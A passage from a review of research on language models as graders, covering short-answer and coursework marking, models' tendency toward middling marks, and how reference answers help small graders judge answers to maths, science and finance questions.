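The steep fall in the right-hand column is less informative than it looks, because an answer counts as hard if many of these same graders got it wrong. They are therefore bound to do badly on the hard ones. Suppose all answers were equally hard, and 17 graders each had an independent 40% chance of grading any one of them correctly. They would still be right only about 24% of the time on the 20% of answers with the most errors.

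Luck explains only part of the difficulty, though. When Cong and colleagues split the graders at random into two halves and estimated difficulty from each half separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.79. And 2.1% is far below the 20% that a random choice among five labels would give, so on these answers either the graders tended to make the same mistakes or the human labels were wrong. A mislabelled answer would look very hard to every competent grader. Some labels may be wrong because Dzikovska and colleagues had converted the SciEntsBank labels from a finer scheme, partly by automatic rules that they knew to be imperfect. A single organizer then checked the whole test set by hand.

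The differences between graders are better evidence. Qwen3.5-9B beat OpenChat-3.5 by six points overall, but on the hardest answers it was right only about a quarter as often. Graders that declined more sharply on SciEntsBank also tended to decline more sharply on Beetle, with a correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation may be a floor effect, since a grader that is poor everywhere has little room to decline.

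The types of error also changed as difficulty rose. Graders increasingly labeled correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers "partially correct", and they often labeled hard answers that were partially correct as "correct".

Cong and colleagues compared the difficulty estimates with measured features of the text. The strongest correlation on SciEntsBank, −0.30, was with entailment, as scored by a separate model. Answers that followed from the reference were easier to grade. (The 2013 test checked the reverse, whether the reference followed from the answer, so an answer that adds a correct detail may score low on this newer measure.) Answers that appeared to contradict the reference were harder to grade, with a correlation of 0.21. So were answers unlike those of other students, also at 0.21, measured by the average distance to the five most similar answers. Sharing words with the reference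 made answers easier to grade, at −0.20, while length made no difference. Beetle gave a similar pattern. These relationships are weak, with even the strongest accounting for only about 9% of the variation in difficulty, but they are consistent in direction, with graders doing best on answers that resemble the reference and other students' answers.

A school could use estimates of a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should mark. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b grade SciEntsBank answers from the unseen subjects as right or wrong, and it agreed with the human markers on 70.4%. They then combined several measures of the model's confidence with a measure of how mixed the human verdicts were on similar answers. Among the 60% of answers with the highest combined confidence, the model agreed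 with the markers on about 90%. Calibrating the combined measure required human marks for a tenth of the answers.

### University coursework

School science is easy for a modern model, so studies of more advanced work should better represent a grader that struggles with the subject. These studies' results differ widely.

The most discouraging results come from Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*. They gave ChatGPT 557 answers from a postgraduate course on treating patients who need breathing machines, along with the marking scheme. Its marks averaged 1.34 points out of 10 below the human marker's, and more than 60% were outside the margin that Jade and Yartsev consider acceptable in an important exam. Cohen's kappa was −0.08, no better than chance. ChatGPT came closest to the human on checklist items, such as naming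 four ways to give oxygen, and did worst where the scheme required judging the quality of an argument. Only one person marked the answers, though, so we don't know how closely a second specialist would have agreed with the first.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used two human marks for every submission. On a computer-vision exam with 570 students, the best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, was given the question, a reference solution and a detailed breakdown of the marks. Its marks differed from the mean of the two human marks by an average of 1.64 out of 35, while the humans differed from each other by 2.61. That comparison favors the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their inconsistency, but the model also did better than a human marker in a second analysis designed to remove this advantage.

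Habibullah and colleagues also took the reference solution away from some graders. Gemini Flash-Lite had been grading 1.78 marks too low on average. Without the reference, it graded 3.30 marks too high, and its typical error grew. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had been grading 7.35 marks too low, but its typical error shrank by 3.12 marks without the reference. Habibullah and colleagues suspect that Qwen had been "over-anchoring", giving too much weight to how closely the student's work resembled the solution. On a second exam, in machine learning, removing the reference made almost no difference to Qwen.

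This resembles what happened with GPT-4 on Beetle. In each of these cases, the reference made the grader harsher, so the same reference can help a grader that would otherwise be too generous and hurt one that is already too severe. Instructions to be strict also helped some graders and hurt others. A short preamble telling the grader to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit to work that doesn't run made 14 of 17 open-weights models unusable on the vision exam. On the machine-learning exam, it improved seven of them because they had been marking too high.

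*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) covers a subject in which many different commands can do the same job. Three instructors marked 1,200 answers from second-year students and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949. The best of four large models, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reached 0.888 against the instructors on a slightly more forgiving version of the measure. Giving the models the instructors' full marking scheme, including alternative solutions and standard deductions, raised agreement by 0.05 to 0.07 for all four. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reference answer, because the paper describes the shorter prompt as omitting the answer, but the prompt it prints has a place for one.

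The detailed results show a weaker trend than the abstract, which reports that agreement fell consistently as the questions became more advanced. With the marking scheme, Gemini's agreement across the four levels of difficulty was 0.894, 0.888, 0.880 and 0.883, and GLM 5 agreed least on the second-easiest level. Questions that are hard for second-year students may not be hard for a model with strong Linux knowledge.

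Good results on one course also don't reliably predict good results on another. In Habibullah and colleagues' study, the 17 open-weights models' rankings on the two exams were essentially uncorrelated (−0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the worst on the vision exam and statistically tied for best on the other. Seuti and Ray Choudhury found that a model's agreement on a set of short English compositions was 9% to 17% lower when it was shown marked examples from a set of science answers instead of from the compositions, though the two tasks are very different.

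Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested transfer between universities within a single discipline. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments, which were essays and other coursework without reference answers, from three British universities. The study measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The best method reached 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model was best at all three. Cambridge students' marks were closer together and so easier to predict, but this explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing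 or the consistency of the human markers.

### Marks drawn towards the middle

Like the small graders that called hard answers "partially correct", all three models that marked the psychology essays tended towards middling marks. They gave marks close to 60 far more often than the human markers did. On average, they overmarked work that people had scored below 50 by 11.6 points and undermarked first-class work (70 and above) by 11.9. When the human marks for two essays differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by about three.

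Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, because an essay with a very high mark has often had a generous marker, and another marker will tend to give it a lower one. The spread of the marks is better evidence because it doesn't depend on sorting the essays by one person's marks. The standard deviation of the models' marks was between 46% and 83% of that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university.

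Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found the same pattern in school essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of those given by 18 open-weights models and 85% of those given by people. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. Larger models were not reliably better. Gemma-4-31B was statistically indistinguishable from GLM-5.2, which has 24 times as many parameters. On a subset of 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with the human scores about as well as two people agree with each other, but with so few essays the estimate is very uncertain.

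A reference and a marking scheme probably weaken the models' tendency to give partial marks more often than instructors do, but don't remove it. On the Linux exam, the instructors gave either zero or full marks to about 907 of the 1,200 answers. GPT 5.2 did so 432 times with the short prompt and 594 times with the full scheme, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so 717 and 779 times.

Most AI benchmarks have no middle mark, so a grader that would have called an answer "partially correct" has to pass or fail it. Doubt that led to cautious marks in these studies then leads to false accepts or false rejects. Using several graders may not help much. In the psychology study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors were independent. Averaging the three models did no better than using the best one alone.

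### Correct answers that look unusual

The most direct evidence on unusual answers comes from a university course that requires proofs. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared human teaching assistants with o3-mini, which also grades Humanity's Last Exam. The model had the instructor's solution and the marking criteria. Graduate and undergraduate assistants gave a solution the same quality category 87% of the time, while o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. On the first of the problem's five linked parts, o3-mini and the graduate assistants agreed on every submission. On the last part, they agreed on a third of submissions, while the two groups of assistants agreed on 93%.

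Mahinpei and colleagues read through the disagreements and found that o3-mini often spotted real mistakes but deducted more marks for them than the assistants did. It also required steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes gave lower marks because a student's approach differed from the instructor's. The researchers don't report how often each problem occurred, and the study covers only 30 submissions, so it shows that a model grader can penalize unfamiliar methods but not how much this affects grades.

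Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues describe a related failure. Some students used file names that they had properly set up in their answer to an earlier task. The models graded each answer separately and deducted marks because the names didn't match the reference solution. The answers were correct, but the prompt didn't include the earlier answers needed to show this. A more capable grader could have flagged this possibility, but it couldn't have confirmed it.

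One question in the ventilation course asked for two ways to rescue a patient whose oxygen level keeps falling. A student could earn 1.5 of the 2 marks with one listed technique and another that was "not on the list but which is still reasonable". The grader therefore had to decide, without a reference, whether an unlisted technique was reasonable. Jade and Yartsev suggest that specialists accept a wider range of approaches than ChatGPT did, especially where medical opinion is divided.

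Older automated graders based on word overlap or similarity had the same weakness. They can work well when the reference answer is narrow but often struggle with valid alternative explanations, according to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026). *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem in general question answering, where graders that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers the references omit. Because the graders share this error, averaging their scores doesn't remove it.

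None of these studies takes a large set of answers known to be right and measures how often the grader rejects them as they become more unusual. Cong and colleagues' isolation measure comes closest, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so an isolated answer could be hard to grade because it is original or because it is muddled.

In nearly all the work on automated grading of students' short answers, the grader knows more about the subject than the student, and an answer that departs from the reference usually does so because the student was brief, confused or clumsy with words. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how atypical wording affects grading, but a poor guide to what happens when the answerer knows more than the grader. Suppose a grader fails every answer that looks unlike the reference. If 30 out of 100 such answers are right, as might happen in a school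 class, it wrongly rejects 30 and is correct about the other 70. If the answers come from a model that knows the subject better than the grader does, and 80 of the 100 are right, it wrongly rejects 80.

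## How much a reference answer helps a weak grader

Research on language models, unlike research on school grading, can show how a reference affects a grader that couldn't have answered the question itself. The boldest claim in this research is that a small, recent model grades about as well as a person when it has a correct reference.

The claim looks strongest on short answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, to compare thousands of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension with reference answers. Two people then marked a sample of 400 answers, half right and half wrong, in the same way without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 97.5% of the sample, a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. The model agreed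 with one of them on 98.8% (0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (0.93), so replacing either person with the model would have changed little. But the answers came from GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash itself, so this is a poor test of how well a weak model grades a much stronger one.

On simple facts, graders were already near this level in 2024. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Llama-3.1 70B mark GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions and measured a kappa of 0.93 against the majority vote of three people. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, they report a kappa of 0.78 for Mistral 7B marking Llama-3.1 70B. Mistral 7B answered 60 of those 100 questions correctly and Llama only 55, so this was not a case of a weak grader marking a stronger candidate, despite the models' sizes.

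### What the claim assumes

Matching an answer to a reference works only if the reference is correct and the question has a single right answer. The claim also requires that comparing two answers take less skill than producing one.

Chandak and colleagues make the point about skill precise by treating each task as a function. A solver G takes a question Q and returns a correct answer, and a matcher M compares a response r with a given answer. When Q has one right answer, the two together make a judge V that needs no reference:

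V(Q, r) = M(Q, r, G(Q))

A stored reference takes the place of G(Q), so the grader needs only M. Suppose a grader can answer 60% of the questions in a benchmark and compares answers correctly 95% of the time. With a reference, it grades 95% of responses correctly. Without one, it is still 95% accurate on the questions it can answer, but on the other 40% it compares each response with its own wrong answer and marks nearly every response wrong. If half the responses to those questions are right, it grades about half of them correctly, and its overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

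Two predictions follow from this invented example about graders that have no reference answer. They should do badly mainly on questions they can't answer themselves, and their errors on those questions should be false rejects. Experiments support the first prediction and contradict the second.

Judging seems about as hard for models as solving. Chandak and colleagues showed Qwen models the options of multiple-choice questions one at a time and asked whether each was correct. The models scored about as well as when they had to produce the answer themselves, and the smaller ones did worse at judging than at answering. But the scoring was strict, because a model got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. Questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, have up to nine wrong options.

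### Questions the grader had got wrong

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested graders separately on the questions they could and couldn't answer. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and worked with specialists to write 160 new ones on business and finance. Each new question took about an hour. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each response. The analysts had a human-written solution and failed a response if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues left out the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, about 13% of the total.

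Five of the six models then served as graders. Each marked the responses with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human-written one. These are the values of Cohen's kappa between each grader and the analysts:

| Grader | Questions it got right: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
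| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When graders had the human reference, it did not matter much whether they could have found the right answer themselves. Averaged over the five graders, kappa rose from 0.18 without a reference to 0.62 with it on questions the grader had got wrong, and from 0.42 to 0.59 on questions the grader had got right. GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts on questions it had got wrong rose from 0.21 to 0.67.

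The questions a grader got wrong are the ones that test the claim. The kappas for the two groups of questions are not strictly comparable, since kappa depends on the share of right answers, which is lower for hard questions. Comparing reference types within each group avoids this problem because the responses are the same.

Krumdick and colleagues also had the graders choose between a right and a wrong response to the same question, which removes the difference in pass rates. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement rose from 0.28 without a reference to 0.80 with the human reference. With its own reference, its agreement fell to 0.14, presumably because it preferred whichever response shared its mistake.

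The human reference also helped, by 0.17 on average, on questions the graders had answered correctly, although the solve-and-compare example implies no gain there. A model that answers a question correctly once may not do so every time, and it may not try to solve the question at all when its task is to grade someone else's answer.

The study's best-known result is that a small grader with good references can beat a large one without them. Over all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references and 0.48 for GPT-4o with none. (The 0.48 is higher than both of GPT-4o's no-reference figures in the table because a grader also gains agreement by passing more answers on easy questions than on hard ones. The table splits the questions, which removes much of that gain.) The result holds only when graders mark responses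 one at a time, a limit the abstract omits. When graders chose between two responses, Qwen with human references reached 0.56 and GPT-4o with its own reached 0.64, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

With the same human references, GPT-4o also stayed ahead of Qwen, by 0.68 to 0.63 on single responses and by 0.85 to 0.56 on pairs. Part of the larger gap on pairs may come from how Krumdick and colleagues scored them. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed, and a tie could never match the analysts' verdict. A small grader that is sensitive to order therefore scores lower even if it reads the reference correctly.

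None of these graders came close to the kappas of 0.93 and 0.97 that Chauhan and colleagues measured. The models were older and the responses longer. The analysts also failed a response for any error, so a grader that compared only final answers would have passed some responses that the analysts failed.

### The reference has to be right

Before running these experiments, Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 had written these answers, and MT-Bench gives them to its grader by default. Fifteen of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 used the correct formula but made an arithmetic error, got an area of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a grader that follows its instructions faithfully would fail every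 candidate that gives the right answer.

Whether a reference is correct matters much more than whether a human wrote it. In a separate comparison on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, human references gave a kappa of 0.69 and GPT-4o's answers, once people had confirmed them, gave 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A reference from a different question gave 0.50, close to the 0.46 for no reference, so the benefit doesn't come from having more text in the prompt. Deliberately wrong references gave 0.21, worse than no reference. A benchmark builder can therefore let a model draft the references as long as someone checks them.

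### The same model as judge and as matcher

Chandak and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3 on the hard MATH problems where a 1.7-billion-parameter matcher, nearly 400 times smaller, reached a Scott's pi of 0.97. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged Qwen2.5-7B's answers without a reference and 0.98 when it matched them to one. The reference reduced its wrong verdicts from about 14 in 100 to about one.

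DeepSeek-V3 judged the candidate poorly without a reference, even though it was far larger. So even a judge stronger than the candidate can need a reference, at least if it doesn't reason at length first. The tiny matcher's success is less surprising, because the answers in MATH are mostly numbers and short expressions that a program can compare. Language models are more useful as matchers when the answers are in words.

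The researchers removed the multiple-choice options from questions in MMLU-Pro and from the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B answer freely. Each model answered 200 of the 800 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro and all 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Two of the researchers independently rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether each response matched the reference, whether the question was specific enough to answer without its options, and whether it had only one right answer. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on each GPQA question with its four responses.

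The results support the strong form of the claim. Small Qwen3 models agreed with a human marker nearly as well as the other human marker did, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout were within the range of human disagreement. Every judge without a reference answer did worse, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Chandak and colleagues also ranked models using three different matchers. The order did not change significantly, and they found no sign that matchers favored their own answers.

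The finding applies only to questions that suit matching, and most MMLU-Pro questions don't. DeepSeek-V3 removed the ones that seemed to depend on their answer options, which left about 5,500 of 12,000. The researchers sampled 800 of these and kept the 493 that both of them considered specific and uniquely answerable. At those rates, fewer than a third of the original questions would survive. GPQA-Diamond lost a little over a third of its questions. Law, psychology and history shrank most, while subjects with numerical answers made up a larger share of what remained.

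The other limit is that the human markers also compared each response with the reference, because few people can tell whether an answer to a GPQA question is true. If the reference was wrong, the people and the matcher would both fail a correct response, and their agreement would stay just as high. The study therefore shows that small models can match answers to a reference about as well as people can, but not how often either correctly judges whether an answer is true. The two people who checked Gemini-2.5-Flash for Chauhan and colleagues also worked from the reference. Krumdick and colleagues' analysts had one too, but they were also trained in finance and could consult outside sources.

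### Too generous without a reference

Judges without a reference mostly err by accepting wrong answers, whereas a grader that worked out its own answer and compared would mostly err by rejecting good responses when its own answer was wrong. When Chandak and colleagues examined the mistakes DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini made without a reference, more than 80% were false accepts. Wrong answers weren't common enough to explain this. The best model they tested got about 60% of the GPQA questions right, so if errors had been spread evenly over right and wrong answers, perhaps 40% or 50% would have been false accepts. GPT-4 grading school science and Gemini Flash-Lite grading university coursework also became more lenient when researchers removed the reference.

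The likely reason is that these judges don't solve the question first. They read the response and look for a mistake, and a fluent wrong answer may not contain an obvious one. Chandak and colleagues say that judges often accept a response without engaging with it deeply.

One MMLU-Pro question shows how easily this could happen. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Google's Gemma 3 27B applied the standard formula, ΔS = nR ln(V₂/V₁), to half a mole of gas and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. Apart from a slight arithmetic error, that is the entropy the gas gains. But the question asks for the total, which includes the surroundings. In a reversible process they lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains, so the answer is 0. A judge that checks the derivation line by line will find little to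 object to, whereas a matcher needs no thermodynamics to see that 2.89 isn't 0.

The figure of 80% may be somewhat too high, because the human verdicts came from matching responses to the reference. Accepting a correct response would count as a false accept if the reference was wrong or the response gave a second valid answer. Filtering out questions with several answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

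Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, and that the gap was largest when the grader had no reference or had written its own. On questions the grader had got wrong, up to one in six of the responses it judged was its own wrong answer, so the low agreement there partly reflects self-preference as well as lack of knowledge. Human references reduced both the overall error rate and this gap.

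### References written by a stronger model

Since a checked answer from a model works nearly as well as one from a person, a strong model could solve each question once and a cheap one could do all the comparing. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested this arrangement with 14 decision models. A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. It doesn't write anything, so it can't reason step by step first.

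Kev-4B, with 4 billion parameters, was one of the smallest of the 14 models. On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one correct and one incorrect response, it picked the correct response 66.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 then wrote a short reference answer for each question, and Kev-4B estimated for each response separately whether its final answer agreed with the reference. Its accuracy rose to 88.0%. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% with these references. None of the eleven differed statistically significantly from GPT-5.6, which scored 93.1% when it reasoned and judged the pairs itself.

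The design overstates how well the graders would judge answers one at a time. A grader scores a point if it gives the right response even a slightly higher probability than the wrong one, including when it would have passed both. That slight preference doesn't help in a benchmark or training run that needs a separate verdict on each answer. The references also came from GPT-5.6 and nobody checked them, so its mistakes as well as its skill carried over to the small graders.

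With a reference, Kev-4B also stopped favoring elaborate answers. On another benchmark, without a reference, it was 26 points less accurate when the wrong response was more elaborate than when the right one was. With a reference, it was about 2 points more accurate when the wrong response was more elaborate. When a grader only has to check whether two final answers agree, length and polish have little effect on its decision.

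Whether the arrangement saves money depends on how many responses share a reference. JudgeBench has only two responses per question, and Subramanian puts the cost with Kev-4B at $4.47 per thousand verdicts, nearly all of it for GPT-5.6's references, compared with $6.76 when GPT-5.6 judges directly. In another test, the graders had to find a correct response among 16. Reference-guided decision models succeeded on 87% to 93% of the questions with a single answer, about as often as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. One of them, Jev, cost about half a cent per question, a sixteenth of what GPT-5.6 cost.

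### Tasks with many good answers

The same method fails when no single answer is right. In RewardBench 2, a grader chooses the best of four responses, so random choice would be correct 25% of the time. On the part that tests whether a response follows precise instructions, Kev-4B chose correctly only 28% of the time with a reference, but 50% of the time when it instead scored each response against a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. On the part that tests whether a response stays on topic, its accuracy fell from 93% without a reference to 70% with one. These figures come from subsets of a 300-question sample, so their exact values are uncertain, but over the whole sample 11 of the 14 models did worse with the reference than with the checklist.

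If the instruction is to describe a beach in exactly thirty words, thousands of descriptions would satisfy it, and comparing each one with a stored description barely helps a grader check the word count.

A reference can still help on open-ended tasks if the grader uses it as an example of a good response. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weights graders with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 1,385 pairs of responses, mostly from tasks that involved following instructions, writing or summarizing. GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as stronger than all 11 graders, wrote the references. The researchers counted how often each grader preferred the same response as human annotators, whose preferences cover style and relevance as well as correctness.

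A standard prompt without a reference averaged 72.3%. A prompt that included GPT-4o's reference but said little about how to use it averaged 74.0%. With the researchers' own prompt, RefEval, the grader was told to check facts against the reference and to treat it as an example of how to follow the instruction. RefEval averaged 79.1%. A variant in which the grader was asked only which response was more similar to the reference averaged 77.7%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on telling the grader how to use the reference.

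Weaker graders tended to gain more, though less than the headline figures suggest. Shi and colleagues report that RefEval raised Llama-3-8B by 17.4 points, from 60.1% to 77.5%. But their own prompt without any reference had already raised it to 72.3%, so the reference accounts for about 5 of those points. Measured against that better-worded prompt, the average gain over all 11 graders was also about 5 points:

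| Grader | Better prompt, no reference | RefEval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | 8.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.7% | 73.2% | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.5% | 77.4% | 2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | 0.3 |

The best grader, Llama-3.1-70B, gained little from GPT-4o's references and even less from those of a much weaker model, the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. On four of the five datasets, it scored 83.2% with no reference, 83.4% with Tulu 2's references, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's.

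Shi and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o as a grader by having an expert rewrite 23 of its references for a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Its accuracy on that set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But all 23 references belonged to pairs that GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly, so the changes could hardly have lowered its score. The three other graders in the test improved by about 2 points each, which is better evidence because nobody had chosen the pairs based on those graders' mistakes.

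### How weak is too weak

A grader still needs some ability to use a reference. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave three sizes of Qwen3 a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had them choose the better of two responses. These are their results on the reasoning tasks in RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 50%:

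| Grader | No reference | With reference | No reference, but reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

The reference improved the scores of the two larger models by about 9 points but didn't help the smallest, which performed at chance with or without it. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the still smaller xVerify-0.5B did well in the work of Li and colleagues, probably because its makers had trained it to judge whether answers match. A small general-purpose model may be unable to follow a prompt that contains a question, a reference and two long responses, even if it could tell whether two short answers are the same.

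The reference is also not enough by itself. Krumdick and colleagues used automatic measures to choose whichever response was more similar to the human reference. The best word-overlap measure reached a kappa of 0.26, and the best embedding reached 0.38. With the same references, the weakest language model reached 0.50 and the strongest reached 0.87.

For all three Qwen models, reasoning before the verdict helped more than the reference did. Subramanian found something similar with Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model the same size as Kev-4B. It scored 84.0% on JudgeBench when it reasoned without a reference, which was statistically indistinguishable from Kev-4B's 88.0% with a reference. Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B's ordinary verdicts on pairs. So on questions a grader can answer itself, a reference mostly saves the time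 of working out the answer. Longer reasoning can't replace the reference on questions the grader would still get wrong, which is where Krumdick and colleagues measured the largest gains.

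## Correct answers in forms the grader cannot recognise

Ballon and colleagues found that their two graders disagreed more as mathematics problems got harder. They conclude that a grader has to improve along with the candidates it marks, because recognising that two expressions are equal can itself take expertise. They therefore dispute, for hard mathematics, the assumption behind using small graders, which is that comparing two answers takes less skill than producing one. They advise benchmark builders to use a grader reliably more competent than the candidates, a gap they call the "evaluator margin", or to add further checks when they can't guarantee that margin.

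In principle, marking an answer can require proving an identity that nobody has yet proved, because the reference may be one side of the identity and the candidate's answer the other. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide in every case whether two formulas in x are equal everywhere, even if the formulas contain nothing more advanced than sines, exponentials and absolute values.

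Most benchmark answers are much less extreme than that. In *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) sampled 200 of their benchmark's Olympiad problems and found that 148 had a number, a single formula or a tuple as the reference answer. The rest had several formulas, a function or a passage of text.

Even a short answer can take some thought to grade, though. One of Gao and colleagues' problems asks for all positive integers m with a certain property. The reference is "m ≠ 1", and a model answered "m ≥ 2". These are equivalent only because m must be a positive integer. GPT-4o, their main grader, passed the answer for this reason.

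### Two graders on the same 4,181 problems

Ballon and colleagues cleaned the benchmark first, so that broken questions would not look like grading errors. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647, and tagged 247 that relied on an image, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were defective. That left 4,181 problems with a definite final answer. Five models from the second half of 2025 answered them, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded all the answers against the same references.

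| Candidate | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 |

Gemini leads by three points when GPT-5 mini grades the answers. When Omni-Judge grades them, Gemini comes third, behind Kimi and a few hundredths of a point behind GPT-5.

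The differences also grow with difficulty. Ballon and colleagues divided the problems into four tiers. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did in the easiest tier and 12.0 points lower in the hardest. For DeepSeek the difference grew from 3.1 to 9.7 points. But in the hardest tier Omni-Judge gave two candidates higher scores than GPT-5 mini did, by 2.3 points for GPT-5 and 3.9 for Kimi, which suggests that it also accepts some wrong answers.

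Two PhD-level mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers to find out which grader was wrong. They set aside 14 cases in which they blamed the dataset, usually because the reference was wrong or incomplete. The published totals include 84 other cases in which one grader was wrong, Omni-Judge in 81 and GPT-5 mini in three. Omni-Judge was therefore at fault in 96.4% of these cases, which is the paper's headline figure. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 90% to 99%, but GPT-5 mini was plainly the better grader.

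The 96.4% figure is a share of the disagreements, not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The two graders disagreed on only 338 of 4,181 answers, or 8%. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge wrongly contradicted GPT-5 mini on about 6.5% of GPT-5's answers. Its overall accuracy could then be as high as 93%, or lower if both graders also made some of the same mistakes, which this audit can't detect.

The published scores also show which way Omni-Judge erred. GPT-5 mini passed about 3,534 of GPT-5's answers and Omni-Judge passed about 3,490. Since they disagreed on 338 answers, GPT-5 mini alone must have passed about 191 and Omni-Judge alone about 147. Some of the 147 were right answers that GPT-5 mini failed because the reference was incomplete, but if the audit is representative, most were wrong answers that Omni-Judge passed.

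If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are taken as correct, Omni-Judge rejected about 5% of the right answers and accepted about 23% of the wrong ones. The incomplete references make the second figure somewhat too high, but false accepts were clearly a large part of the problem. Ballon and colleagues give "failed to assess equivalence" as the main reason for Omni-Judge's errors, a category that includes both missing an equivalence and seeing one that isn't there. The grader's leniency may also explain the odd results in the hardest tier, where candidates get more problems wrong and the grader therefore has more chances to accept a wrong answer.

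### A sum and its closed form

In the hardest example that Ballon and colleagues describe, the grader had to decide whether two expressions are equal for every positive whole number n:

Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summed over i from 1 to n, and ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉

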